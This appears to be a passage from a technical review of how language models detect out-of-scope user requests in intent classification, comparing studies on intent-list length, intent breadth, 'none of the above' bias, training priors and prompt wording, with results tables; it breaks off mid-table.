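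The closest evidence on larger models comes from *Skill-Use* (2026), which tested whether AI agents use "skills" at the right time. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one procedure, and an agent should load it only if the task calls for that procedure. On 53 tasks where the skill did not apply, the six models mostly behaved alike. None used the skill when the task contained a clear sign that it did not fit, such as the name of a different software framework. But all six wrongly used it when asked for a document whose topic overlapped with the skill's, even though writing the document did not require the procedure. These two cases resemble far-OOD and near-OOD requests, respectively.

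The models disagreed on only nine tasks, and the unnecessary skill uses on those tasks came mainly from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. *Skill-Use* describes these two as the closest to a "skill-first" setup, so the cause may be a tendency to load skills rather than model size. Loading an unneeded skill also differs from misunderstanding a request, because the agent may still complete the task correctly.

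## What happens when the list of intents grows or its intents get broader?

The datasets compared so far differ in many ways besides the number of intents, but a few experiments change the list and keep most other things fixed. In most of these, models catch fewer OOD requests as the list grows, although the drop was much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5.

### From five intents to 40

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 lists of 5 to 40 known intents and tested it with each list on requests from 20 unseen intents. The prompt contained zero, one, three or five randomly chosen examples per known intent. The table compares GPT-3.5's OOD recall, as a percentage, with that of the trained classifier UniNL.

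| Known intents | No examples | One example | Three examples | Five examples | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 78.1 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 45.6 | 40.9 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

Without examples, recall fell from 72.6% to 31.9%, and all of the drop came by 30 intents. UniNL lost about 14 points over the same range.

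The published F1 scores imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected about 2% of known requests with five intents and about 12% with 40. It therefore got worse on both known and unseen requests, which a growing reluctance to answer "unknown" would not explain. Its AUROC, calculated with the formula for systems that return only a label, fell from 0.85 to 0.60, while UniNL's fell from 0.85 to 0.83. With five intents, GPT-3.5 separated known from unseen requests about as well as UniNL, a trained classifier, without any training data.

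Examples had a different effect. These are the results for 40 intents, with the last two columns calculated from the published scores:

| Examples per intent | Known-intent accuracy | OOD recall | False rejection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.3% | 31.9% | about 12% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 45.6% | about 12% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 83.1% | 40.9% | about 7% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 86.8% | 32.8% | about 3% | 0.65 |

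Going from one example to five raised known-intent accuracy by 10 points and lowered OOD recall by 13. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples of known intents act as noise when the model has to detect unseen ones. The false rejection rate suggests a simpler explanation, that GPT-3.5 accepted more requests of every kind when it had more examples. Most of the gain in accuracy could come from known requests that it had previously flagged. AUROC hardly changed, so the extra examples mainly reduced false rejections while increasing the number of OOD requests the model missed.

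The individual figures are noisy. With 20 intents, for example, recall rises and then falls as examples are added. Wang and colleagues fix the number of unseen intents at 20 but do not say whether they used the same 20 in every test, so some differences between rows may come from which intents they drew.

### GPT-4o on longer lists

Sali and Toraman repeated the test with GPT-4o and a more controlled design. They set aside a quarter of each dataset's intents as unseen and kept that set the same throughout. They then listed a third, two thirds or all of the remaining intents, so that each longer list contained the shorter one. The few-shot prompts had up to ten examples per intent.

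| Dataset | Known intents | Zero-shot OOD recall (%) | Few-shot OOD recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 37, 74, 112 | 87.4, 82.1, 78.7 | 91.0, 86.8, 78.1 |
| DSTC Finance | 9, 18, 29 | 98.1, 94.6, 92.3 | 96.1, 90.8, 92.7 |
| In-house insurance | 17, 33, 51 | 89.9, 82.5, 81.9 | 87.9, 80.0, 63.7 |

Sali and Toraman conclude that current models handle long lists far better than earlier ones. They compare a loss of about 50 points in GPT-3.5's OOD F1 with a loss of about 6 points in GPT-4o's F1 on CLINC150. That comparison overstates the improvement, because GPT-3.5's list grew eightfold and GPT-4o's only tripled. When GPT-3.5's list tripled from 10 to 30 intents, its zero-shot recall fell by 21 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 6 to 9 points when its lists tripled. The improvement is still large, but some of it may reflect the data. CLINC150 covers ten domains, while BANKING77, the dataset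 named in Wang and colleagues' graphs, covers one.

The exception is the few-shot prompt on the insurance data, where recall fell by 24 points. Sali and Toraman point to the small number of examples, only about five per intent. But the shortest list had equally few and did well, so the small number of examples cannot be the only cause. They also warn that the effects of list length and example count may depend on each other.

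Part of the fall probably reflects a tradeoff between catching OOD requests and wrongly flagging known ones. With 51 insurance intents, GPT-3.5 caught fewer OOD requests with the few-shot prompt than with the zero-shot prompt. But its F1 for separating known from unseen intents was higher with the few-shot prompt (81.3% against 72.1%), so it must have flagged far fewer known requests by mistake.

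### Broader intents

Intents also differ in how wide a range of requests they cover. Arora and colleagues varied this breadth separately from the number of intents. They wrote requests for 20 narrow shopping intents. In ten of them, the user asks for a recommendation, as in "show laptops under 50k". In the other ten, the user asks about particular products, as in "are these laptops under 50k". Both groups cover the same ten topics, including budget, customer reviews and delivery time.

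Each broader intent combined two to five narrow ones chosen at random from the same group. A list contained one to five intents of equal breadth, and each combination of list length and breadth had ten random datasets. Of the ten requests for each narrow intent, five served as examples, and the other five, with three paraphrases of each, served as tests.

Suppose a merged intent covers recommendations by budget, reviews or delivery time. A request for the most popular recent laptops then has an unseen intent, unless another listed intent covers it. To flag the request, the model has to notice that the merged intent covers recommendations, but not by popularity.

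AUROC fell for Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B as the intents got broader and as their number grew. It fell significantly less for the version of SetFit trained with artificial OOD requests. Broader intents barely affected the language models' accuracy on known requests, so a designer who checks only that accuracy would miss the drop in AUROC. Adding more intents did lower accuracy, but by less than it lowered AUROC.

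The design has some weaknesses. Arora and colleagues calculated the language models' AUROC from yes-or-no decisions and SetFit's from graded scores, which usually gives the graded system an advantage. The change in each model's score is therefore more informative than the gap between SetFit and the language models. There were also only 20 narrow intents. Four broad intents that cover five each use them all, so the results for broad intents stop at shorter lists. If the unseen requests came from the leftover narrow intents, as seems likely, a broader list also left a smaller and different set of unseen requests to detect.

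### Newer tests of option count

*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested short lists on CLINC150. For each request, a word-matching search ranked the 150 intents by similarity, and the list included the top two, five or ten plus a "none" option. Every list length was tested on the same 100 OOD requests, and each longer list contained the shorter ones, so any change in recall must come from the added intents. Laya is a decision model like Jev, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small language model. The AUROC column again comes from the label-only formula.

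| Model | OOD recall with 2, 5 and 10 intents (%) | False rejection rate (%) | AUROC with 2 and 10 intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84, 77, 75 | 3.3, 4.2, 3.1 | 0.90, 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85, 67, 63 | 6.3, 2.8, 2.4 | 0.89, 0.80 |
| Laya | 83, 92, 99 | 15.2, 30.4, 48.8 | 0.84, 0.75 |

Laya seems to improve with a longer list, but with ten intents it also flagged almost half of the known requests. All three models became worse at telling known requests from unseen ones as the list grew. False rejection rates are less comparable across list lengths than recall, because they cover only known requests whose intent was on the list, and longer lists included more of these requests.

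Classifying requests whose intent is on the list also gets harder as the list grows, but more gradually. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* tested each model on the same 600 CLINC150 requests with 5, 20, 50 and 150 options, always including the correct one. Jev's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 91.3%, and the open language model Gemma-4-31B's fell from 99.5% to 94.2%. AI agents that choose between software tools show a similar pattern. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), several models completed fewer tasks as the number of irrelevant tools increased.

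A model can flag most OOD requests even when the list of intents is long. With all 150 CLINC150 intents and an out-of-scope option on the list, the open language model Qwen3.6-27B flagged 88% of OOD requests, about the same share as Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged in the test by Rodrigues and Vas.

### Near matches, long prompts and overlapping labels

The most obvious reason for the decline is that a longer list contains more near matches for each unseen request. Suppose every intent had the same independent probability q of looking like a fit. The model would flag an unseen request only if none of the N intents looked like one, so

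OOD recall = (1 − q)^N

Suppose each listed intent has the same independent chance, q, of wrongly matching an unseen request, so that recall with n intents is (1 − q)^n. GPT-3.5's zero-shot recall of 72.6% with five intents gives a q of about 6%. The formula then predicts 53% with ten intents, close to the 51.7% that Wang and colleagues observed. But it predicts 28% with 20 intents and 8% with 40, where they observed 48.5% and 31.9%. The real decline levels off, probably because some unseen requests closely resemble an intent on even a short list, while others resemble none however long the list gets.

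This suggests that which intents are on the list matters more than how many there are. The test with short CLINC150 lists supports this. In one condition, each request had a known intent, but the list contained only the five most similar wrong ones. Jev flagged 63.7% of these requests and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 45.0%. They flagged 77% and 67% of the separately collected OOD requests with lists of the same length.

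Sali and Toraman's results are also evidence against the idea that a longer list by itself lowers recall. In a second set of zero-shot runs, they cut GPT-4o's list from half of a dataset's intents to the five most similar to the request. Recall fell on all six datasets, by 1 to 8 points, though it should have risen if the less similar intents had been causing errors. Perhaps the longer list had shown the model how finely the system divides its domain.

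With ten examples per intent, the same cut raised recall on all six datasets, by 1 to 12 points. The cut also removed hundreds of example requests from the prompt, so prompt length may matter when there are many examples. Wang and colleagues also attribute some of GPT-3.5's errors to long prompts. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Arora and colleagues saw the decline with no more than five intents, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 22 points between two intents and ten. GPT-4o's recall was also much lower on the insurance data than on CLINC150, even though its longest insurance prompt held fewer than 300 examples and its longest CLINC150 prompt had room for about 1,100.

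Overlapping labels are a third possible explanation. As GPT-3.5's list of intents grew, a larger share of its errors on known requests came from choosing the wrong known intent instead of rejecting the request as unseen. Wang and colleagues read this as growing confusion between labels. Such overlap should lower both accuracy on known requests and recall on unseen ones, as happened with GPT-3.5. It does not explain the breadth experiment, where the language models still sorted known requests well but got worse at detecting unseen ones.

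None of these experiments can fully separate the three causes, because adding an intent usually adds a possible match, text and overlap together. A better test would start from one list and add either 50 intents from the same domain or 50 from unrelated domains, with descriptions of equal length. CLINC150's ten domains would allow a smaller version of this test.

### Designing the list

Arora and colleagues recommend narrow intents and short lists. These goals conflict because splitting a broad intent into five narrow ones makes the list longer. Their experiment does not show which matters more for a system with dozens of intents, because none of its lists had more than five.

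A reasonable compromise is to merge intents only when the system would respond to them in the same way, and to state the merged intent's limits in its description. The description "Recommends laptops by price or customer rating" gives a model grounds to reject a request for the most popular laptop, while "laptop recommendations" does not. The experiments did not test descriptions with such limits.

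Designers should also repeat the OOD test whenever they add intents, even if the new ones work well. GPT-4o's few-shot recall on the insurance data fell by 16 points when the list grew from 33 intents to 51, although the unseen requests had not changed.

Another option is to show the model only the most relevant intents for each request. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, chose these with a small BERT classifier, keeping the most probable intents until their probabilities added up to at least 0.85. On conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, which cover eight intents, this halved the average length of the list and raised OOD F1 for all three language models they tried.

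The gains are less certain than they look, because only 27 of the 160 test requests were OOD. Judging by the published scores, DeepSeek-R1 70B caught nine of them, up from six. Mixtral caught 15, up from two, but also wrongly flagged 32 known requests, up from one. On a set of television dialogues with 30 intents, the shorter lists made almost no difference to OOD F1 for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3. Castillo-López and colleagues note that many of that set's intents overlap, and even people reached only 60% accuracy on it.

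A shortlist can also leave out the correct intent. If the model then flags the request, it is right about the list it was given but wrongly rejects a request the system supports. The shortlist left out the correct intent for a little under 10% of requests in Castillo-López and colleagues' validation data. On CLINC150, the word-matching search missed it for 10% of known requests with two intents on the list and for 2% with ten. Varying the length of the list may help. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length varied with the query and 87.1% of the time when the list always had five tools. That test didn't measure whether the model could tell that no tool fitted.

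Asking a model to choose a domain first and then an intent within it keeps both lists short, but it worked badly for decision models. Jev labelled 67.3% of CLINC150's known requests correctly this way, compared with 91.3% when given all 150 intents at once. It chose the wrong domain for about 30% of requests, and the second question cannot correct that mistake.

Finally, designers should check that the whole list reaches the model. Laya's English version has room for 192 tokens of option text. With 50 options, it cut off every description, and its accuracy was 2.0%, down from 85.2% with 20 options. It then chose mostly by position, picking from the first fifth of the list for 84% of requests.

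## Why do language models pick a listed intent instead of "none of these"?

Researchers have offered four explanations for why a model picks a listed intent when "none of these" is also an option. The model's general knowledge may override the system's own definitions, or those definitions may be too vague to exclude anything. Models may also avoid "none" in every kind of task, or their training may have rewarded them for picking a listed answer. All four can be true at once. A longer list gives a model more wrong intents to choose from, but its length does not explain why the model picks one of them over "none of these".

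### General knowledge and the system's definitions

Wang and colleagues attribute most of GPT-3.5's errors to a conflict between what the model had learned from general text and what the labels meant in the banking system. They describe three types of error, with an example of each.

Wang and colleagues call one type of error false association. In one example, a customer asks, "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?" A top-up is money that a customer adds to an account, and no listed intent covers cancelled top-ups. GPT-3.5 chose the intent for charges on top-ups by bank transfer. According to Wang and colleagues, it had linked the cancellation to a charge.

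Another type of error comes from a lack of domain knowledge. Given the query "What happened to where my top-up was canceled?", GPT-3.5 chose "declined transfer". Wang and colleagues say it treated topping up and transferring as the same thing, whereas BANKING77 has separate intents for them.

The remaining type, focus deviation, occurs when the model concentrates on the wrong part of a request. "How do I transfer funds from my American Express into my account?" belongs to the intent for supported cards and currencies, but GPT-3.5 answered "unknown", apparently because the customer did not say which account "my account" was. This is a false rejection, so it can't help explain why models accept too many requests.

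Wang and colleagues do not count how many errors belong to each type. Their standard prompts also asked only for a label, so the causes they give are probably their own interpretation of the wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 may have understood both requests about cancelled top-ups and chosen the nearest label left. BANKING77's intent for reverted top-ups would probably cover both requests, and the test presumably hid it. The two requests mean almost the same thing but got different labels, and a fixed misunderstanding of "top-up" would more likely have produced the same label twice. However, the lists of intents may have differed between the two requests, because Wang and colleagues drew the hidden intents at random several times.

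Löwe and Silcock give a clearer case of general knowledge misleading a model. Their system uses agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 to sort unlabelled texts into groups and describe each group. When the agents sorted BANKING77, one read the message "I didn't receive the right amount of cash back". The system took "cash back" in its usual sense and created a group for customers whose loyalty reward was too small. Later messages fitted this group badly, with an average confidence of 2.4 out of 5. A search then found at least 15 messages about cash machines that had paid out the wrong amount, and none about loyalty rewards. Several of these customers used "cash back" to mean getting their missing money back. After an agent rewrote the description based on the bank's own messages, the average confidence rose to at least 4.3.

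If misleading associations with label names caused false acceptances, hiding the names should reduce them. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* replaced the names with neutral codes, kept the descriptions, and found the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B's rejection rate for texts whose correct label was missing fell by 20 percentage points on news topics and by 31 points on types of encyclopedia entry, while its false rejections did not change. The comparisons used only 20 and 18 texts, and the labels were topics instead of intents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, names seem to help a model determine what an option excludes.

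A direct test would change one definition while keeping the request and the list the same. A narrow version of "declined transfer" would cover payments to other people and explicitly exclude top-ups, while a broad version would cover any movement of money that failed. A model that follows definitions should choose this intent for the cancelled top-up only under the broad version. If it chooses the intent under both, something other than the definition is determining its choice. Repeating the test with invented product names, which have no everyday meaning, would show whether general knowledge was responsible.

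### Vague boundaries

Sometimes it is unclear from the list what an intent covers. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a customer writes "I don't understand how to top up my account", which is labelled OOD in the test. GPT-3.5 recognised that the customer was asking how to top up but still chose a listed intent. From a short name alone, a model cannot tell whether an intent about top-ups also covers general questions about them.

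If vague names were the main problem, clear descriptions should solve it. Löwe and Silcock come close to testing this on CLINC150. Their agents wrote a description for each of about 150 groups, and GPT-5 mini assigned all 5,500 test requests to these groups using only the names and descriptions. It could also choose "Out of scope", which the prompt reserved for cases where "the text is genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit".

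GPT-5 mini flagged 891 of the 1,000 OOD requests (89.1% recall) and wrongly flagged 96 of the 4,500 known ones (a 2.1% false rejection rate). Its AUROC is 0.93 by the formula for systems that return only a label. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged almost as many OOD requests with only the intents' names, so high recall on this dataset does not require intent descriptions.

Löwe and Silcock found three recurring causes of the errors that remained:

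| Cause | Example request | What the classifier did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stretched a neighbouring intent | "what is the cashback rate for my credit card" | Chose the intent for the current balance of rewards | False acceptance |
| The description was narrower than the dataset's intent | "how can i unfreeze my bank account" | Flagged it, because the description covered only why an account is blocked | False rejection |
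| It read an indirect request literally | "sorry i missed that" | Flagged it as an apology instead of a request to repeat something | False rejection |

Only the stretched intents led to false acceptances, and vague descriptions do not explain those errors. The description of the rewards intent clearly concerned a balance, but the request was about a rate. The classifier also assigned "restart my newspaper delivery for monday" to the intent for placing an order, calling it only the "closest" fit. The wording of the "Out of scope" option may be partly responsible, since it included an instruction not to flag a request just because the fit was poor.

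In a second run, the classifier put 711 of the 1,000 OOD requests into listed groups, compared with 109 in the earlier run, because the list covered more. The agents had created broad groups for general knowledge and household advice. Many of the classifier's answers were reasonable, since a trivia question belongs in a general knowledge group. They count as errors only because CLINC150's designers labeled those requests OOD. Each run redid every random step, but Löwe and Silcock attribute the difference mainly to the new groups.

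Human judgement could separate errors caused by vague intent lists from errors caused by the model. Several people would label each OOD request using the same list and descriptions as the model, without seeing the official label. The boundary is unclear if they disagree or choose a listed intent, but if they all choose "none" and the model does not, the error comes from the model. Comparing the model's false acceptance rates on the unclear requests and on those everyone labelled "none" would show how much vagueness contributes.

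### "None of the above" in exams

Some researchers suspect that models avoid "none" whatever the task. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They selected questions that would still make sense without their correct answer and prepared three versions of each: the original, one with "None of the above" in place of the correct answer, and one with it in place of a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

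| Model | Original question | "None" is correct | "None" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9 | 60.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0 | 38.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.2 | 38.5 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

All 28 models did worse when "None of the above" was correct, and their average accuracy fell by more than half. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Subject knowledge cannot explain the whole drop, because Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B answered the same share of the original questions correctly, but Gemma was right almost twice as often when the answer was "None of the above".

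The drop in accuracy was 18% in college mathematics but 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematical problem works out the answer first and then sees that it is missing, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options. Detecting intents from a list in the prompt is probably more like the business ethics questions. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), a study of multiple-choice question answering, proposes that models pick whichever option looks least wrong. Most of the models it tested failed to choose "None of the above" when it replaced the right answer, even after seeing examples in which it was correct. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the exceptions, although GPT-4o mini still lost 40 points in Tam and colleagues' test.

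The wording of the option also matters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 32.3% of such questions correctly when the option read "None of the above" and 13.4% when it read "Answer not found".

People also struggle when "None of the above" is the correct answer. In one study of students that Tam and colleagues cite, the average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. Some of the changed questions may also still have had a defensible answer among the other options. GPT-4o was used to select suitable questions, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with human judgement only 72.4% of the time. An exam also differs from a dialogue system, whose prompt can tell the model to expect requests that fit none of the listed intents.

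Researchers could test for a bias against "none of these" by presenting the same requests in two ways. In one, the model chooses from the full list of intents, including "none of these". In the other, it answers a separate yes-or-no question for each intent, and the system flags the request as out-of-distribution (OOD) if every answer is no. If the model is biased against "none of these", it should catch more OOD requests with the yes-or-no questions. If the labels are the problem, it should answer yes to the same wrong intents it chose from the list. The test should also count supported requests that are wrongly flagged, because separate questions may change how often the model answers yes to any request.

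### Rejecting unfamiliar documents

A model's bias against "none" can also show up in document classification. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a dataset of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and résumés. They gave four language models the text of 2,909 documents that belong to none of the categories, including court filings and sheet music. Each prompt offered "none of the above" as a seventeenth option and told the model to use it only for a document outside all 16 categories, not when it was unsure which of two categories was right.

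They tried three prompts. One gave only the category names, one added definitions based on what the dataset's categories contain, and one added general dictionary definitions. The table gives the percentage of documents each model rejected.

| Model | Names only | Dataset definitions | Dictionary definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1 | 8.3 | 20.1 |
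| gpt-oss-20b | 37.2 | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.2 | 50.7 | 64.2 |

Of the four models, Llama 4 Maverick rejected the fewest documents, although it was the best at sorting documents that did belong to a category. On a separate set of newer documents, with no "none" option in the prompt, it labelled 87.8% correctly.

Mistral 7B often invented a label such as "legal_document" instead of choosing "none of the above". Larson and Leach count these invented labels as rejections, and they make up more than half of Mistral's rejections under every prompt. In these cases the model had apparently detected that no category fitted but still did not choose "none of the above". This fits a bias against "none" better than it fits unclear categories.

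The dataset definitions also had mixed effects, raising the rejection rate for Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b but lowering it for Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. If vague category names were the main cause, more precise definitions should have helped all four models.

Larson and Leach point out that they did not measure false rejections, so these figures do not show how well the models tell unfamiliar documents from familiar ones. The dictionary definitions may have helped the models recognise unfamiliar documents, or may only have made them more likely to reject any document.

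A high rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret. With the dictionary definitions, Qwen 3 32B rejected 64.2% of the documents. Its label-only AUROC would be 0.80 if it also rejected 5% of familiar documents, but 0.50 if it rejected 64.2% of them. A low rate is more informative. Llama 4 Maverick rejected at most 8.0%, so its AUROC could not exceed 0.54 even if it never rejected a familiar document.

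In one task from the benchmark of typed decision models, each model had to choose the type of an encyclopedia entry from 13 options or say that none applied. When the correct type was missing, Laya rejected 84.8% of entries, Jev 82.4% and Qwen2.5-7B 25.0%. But Laya also rejected 29.0% of entries whose correct type was listed. Jev chose the correct type for 97.4% of those entries, so it rejected at most 2.6%. Jev's AUROC was therefore at least 0.90, compared with 0.78 for Laya. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct type almost as often as Jev (96.9%), but its AUROC was only about 0.61.

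### What training rewards

If a task gives no credit for leaving a question blank and no penalty for a wrong answer, a guess can only help the score. This argument does not carry over directly to intent detection, where "none of these" is a real answer and earns credit when it is right. Training could still discourage models from choosing it if "none" was seldom the right answer in the training material. Such options appear to be rare in exams, since only 352 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU (2.5%) originally had one.

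A learned expectation that "none" is rarely correct could have a large effect. Suppose that a request's wording is 20 times as likely to come from a user with an unseen intent as from a user with the closest known intent. If one request in five is OOD, the odds that a request is OOD are 1 to 4 before reading it and 20 to 4 after, or an 83% chance. If a model instead gives "none" a prior probability of 1 in 50, the odds go from 1 to 49 to 20 to 49, or a 29% chance. The model would then choose the listed intent even though it gave the wording the correct weight.

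There is little direct evidence for this explanation. The closest is an experiment by Tam and colleagues, who trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on different mixtures of questions. The baseline copy trained only on questions without a "none" option. Another copy also trained on questions where "None of the above" was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, and it learned from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training.

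| Question | MMLU, baseline | MMLU, trained with "none" | GPQA, baseline | GPQA, trained with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 63.6 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| "None" is correct | 28.5 | 57.7 | 18.2 | 38.9 |
| "None" is wrong | 64.1 | 54.7 | 39.0 | 30.0 |

The extra training doubled accuracy on both tests when "none" was correct, but it lowered accuracy by about nine points when "none" was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing "none" more often. Average accuracy across the two kinds of question still rose by about ten points on MMLU and six on GPQA, so the model also became somewhat better at judging when to choose it.

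The experiment shows that training can change how often a model answers "none", but not that a model's original training caused the bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 caught more OOD requests than the older text-davinci models because its training included supervised examples of following instructions. But they also describe the text-davinci models as trained on human instructions, so the difference remains unexplained.

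The problem may come from the base model, since extra training for making decisions did not fix it in Clef-Flash. According to Larson and Leach, Clef-Flash adds small trainable parts to Qwen3.5-9B and leaves the original model unchanged. Of the 144 OOD contact-centre requests that Laskar and colleagues used, Clef-Flash caught nine and Qwen3.5-9B caught 16. The extra training did help a little in the same study's other task, recognising that no knowledge base article was relevant.

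A better experiment would train copies of the same base model on sets of examples where "none" is correct 0%, 5% or 20% of the time, then test them on a domain new to all of them. If training only teaches the model how often to expect "none", a larger share of "none" examples should reduce false acceptances and raise false rejections. If it also teaches the model to check a request against each definition, the model should make fewer false acceptances at the same false rejection rate.

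### Models of the same size

Laskar and colleagues' results are hard to explain with a single cause. Four of the models they tested have 26 or 27 billion parameters and received the same requests, intents and descriptions. Qwen-3.8-27B caught 81% of the OOD requests, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B, OpenJev and Clef caught between 18% and 29%. If vague descriptions were the only cause, the four models should have done about equally badly. A difference in general knowledge also seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the three weaker detectors labelled known requests more accurately than Qwen-3.8-27B did.

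Model size affected recall less than the choice of model. Going from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters raised recall by 17 points for OpenJev and 12 points for Clef, while Qwen-3.8-27B and Clef differed by 63 points at the same size.

The gap may arise only because Qwen-3.8-27B needs less evidence before it answers "none", not because it understands requests much better. Suppose each model scores how unusual each request looks, the scores for known and OOD requests follow bell curves of equal width, and the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 14% of known requests would then catch 82% of OOD requests, while a stricter one that flags only 0.5% of known requests would catch about 27%. These figures are close to the results for Qwen-3.8-27B and OpenJev, respectively, so the models' answers alone cannot rule out that the two have the same underlying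 ability and different thresholds.

The evidence best fits a combination of causes. The listed intents and their descriptions determine which OOD requests have a close match, and the model's training probably determines how close a match must be for the model to accept it. The claim that general knowledge overrides the definitions has the weakest support, because it rests on a few examples with no count of how often this happens.

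The model answers Laskar and colleagues collected could test this account. GPT-6 Luna flagged 82 of the 144 OOD requests and Clef flagged 26. If the models rank the requests similarly by how unusual they are and differ only in their thresholds, nearly all of Clef's 26 should be among GPT-6 Luna's 82. If the models flagged requests independently, only about 15 would be.

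## Do prompt wording, examples and reasoning help?

Rewriting the prompt changes how many requests a language model flags as "none of these", sometimes by 20 points or more. This may be because it changes how much evidence the model needs before giving that answer. It is less clear whether rewriting also makes the model better at telling unseen requests from known ones, because OOD recall and OOD F1 reflect both effects.

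### Five prompts for one model

Wang and colleagues kept the task and the model fixed and changed only the prompt. They chose Llama 2 70B Chat, an open model, because OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT. Their published scores imply that about 51% of the test requests were OOD, which fits BANKING77 with half of its intents hidden. They compared their original zero-shot prompt with four variants:

- The "detector" variant gave the model the role of an OOD detector instead of an intent detector.
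- The "discovery" variant asked the model to name the new intent instead of answering "unknown".
- The "reason" variant asked for a reason before the answer.
- The "order" variant moved the customer's request ahead of the task description.

| Prompt | Known-intent accuracy | OOD recall | OOD F1 | False rejection rate (calculated) | Separation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 49.5% | 56.6% | about 26% | 0.63 |
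| Detector | 61.6% | 40.8% | 51.1% | about 19% | 0.63 |
| Discovery | 63.3% | 28.4% | 40.7% | about 12% | 0.63 |
| Reason | 55.5% | 42.0% | 50.9% | about 24% | 0.52 |
| Order | 51.8% | 33.4% | 42.1% | about 26% | 0.22 |

The last column measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, whatever its threshold. As in the comparison of Qwen-3.8-27B with OpenJev, it assumes that the scores of known and OOD requests follow bell curves of equal width. It gives the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

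separation = z(OOD recall) − z(false rejection rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For the original prompt, this gives −0.013 − (−0.645) = 0.63. The AUROC formula for systems that return only a label is less useful here, because its value changes when the threshold moves, even if the scores behind the answers stay the same.

The original, detector and discovery prompts separated OOD requests from known ones equally well. The detector and discovery prompts caught fewer OOD requests than the original but also wrongly flagged fewer known ones, as a stricter threshold for flagging would. The detector result is still odd, because telling a model to act as an OOD detector should make it flag more requests. However, the original prompt that Wang and colleagues print already calls the model an "out-of-domain intent detector", so it is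 unclear how much the role changed.

The order variant's detection rate for OOD requests was 16 points lower than the original's, and it wrongly flagged just as many known requests. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model did not retain the start of a long prompt. They also think that asking for reasons led the model to rely more on incorrect information about banking. None of the four variants improved separation, and the original prompt's score of 0.63 is itself poor, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may react differently to the same changes.

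### Asking directly whether a request is new

In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) compared two prompts for detecting unseen intents. In the implicit prompt, they gave the model example requests with their intents, asked which intent the new request belonged to, and added "If unsure, answer unknown". In the explicit prompt, they labelled the same kind of examples "inlier" and asked whether the new request was an outlier with a different intent. The explicit prompt only separates known from unseen intents, so a system that uses it needs another prompt to choose the intent.

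They tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, a dataset with 64 intents such as setting an alarm. They hid 20% of the intents and ran each combination of model and dataset five times, which gave 60 results per prompt. Each prompt contained the five known examples most similar to the request.

The implicit prompt had higher OOD precision in nearly every pairing, and the explicit prompt had higher OOD recall and F1 in almost as many. Grote and colleagues suggest that a direct question about outliers biases the model toward finding one and focuses it on differences. In the implicit prompt, "unknown" is one answer among several, so the model chooses it only when the mismatch is large.

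That explanation describes a change of threshold, which alone can raise F1. In the example below, a model has a separation of 1.64 under both prompts, but it flags 5% of known requests with the cautious prompt and 25% with the eager one. The table compares a test where 38% of requests are OOD, roughly the share in Grote and colleagues' design, with traffic where 2% are.

| Prompt | OOD recall | False rejection rate | Precision, 38% OOD | F1, 38% OOD | Precision, 2% OOD | F1, 2% OOD |
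|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
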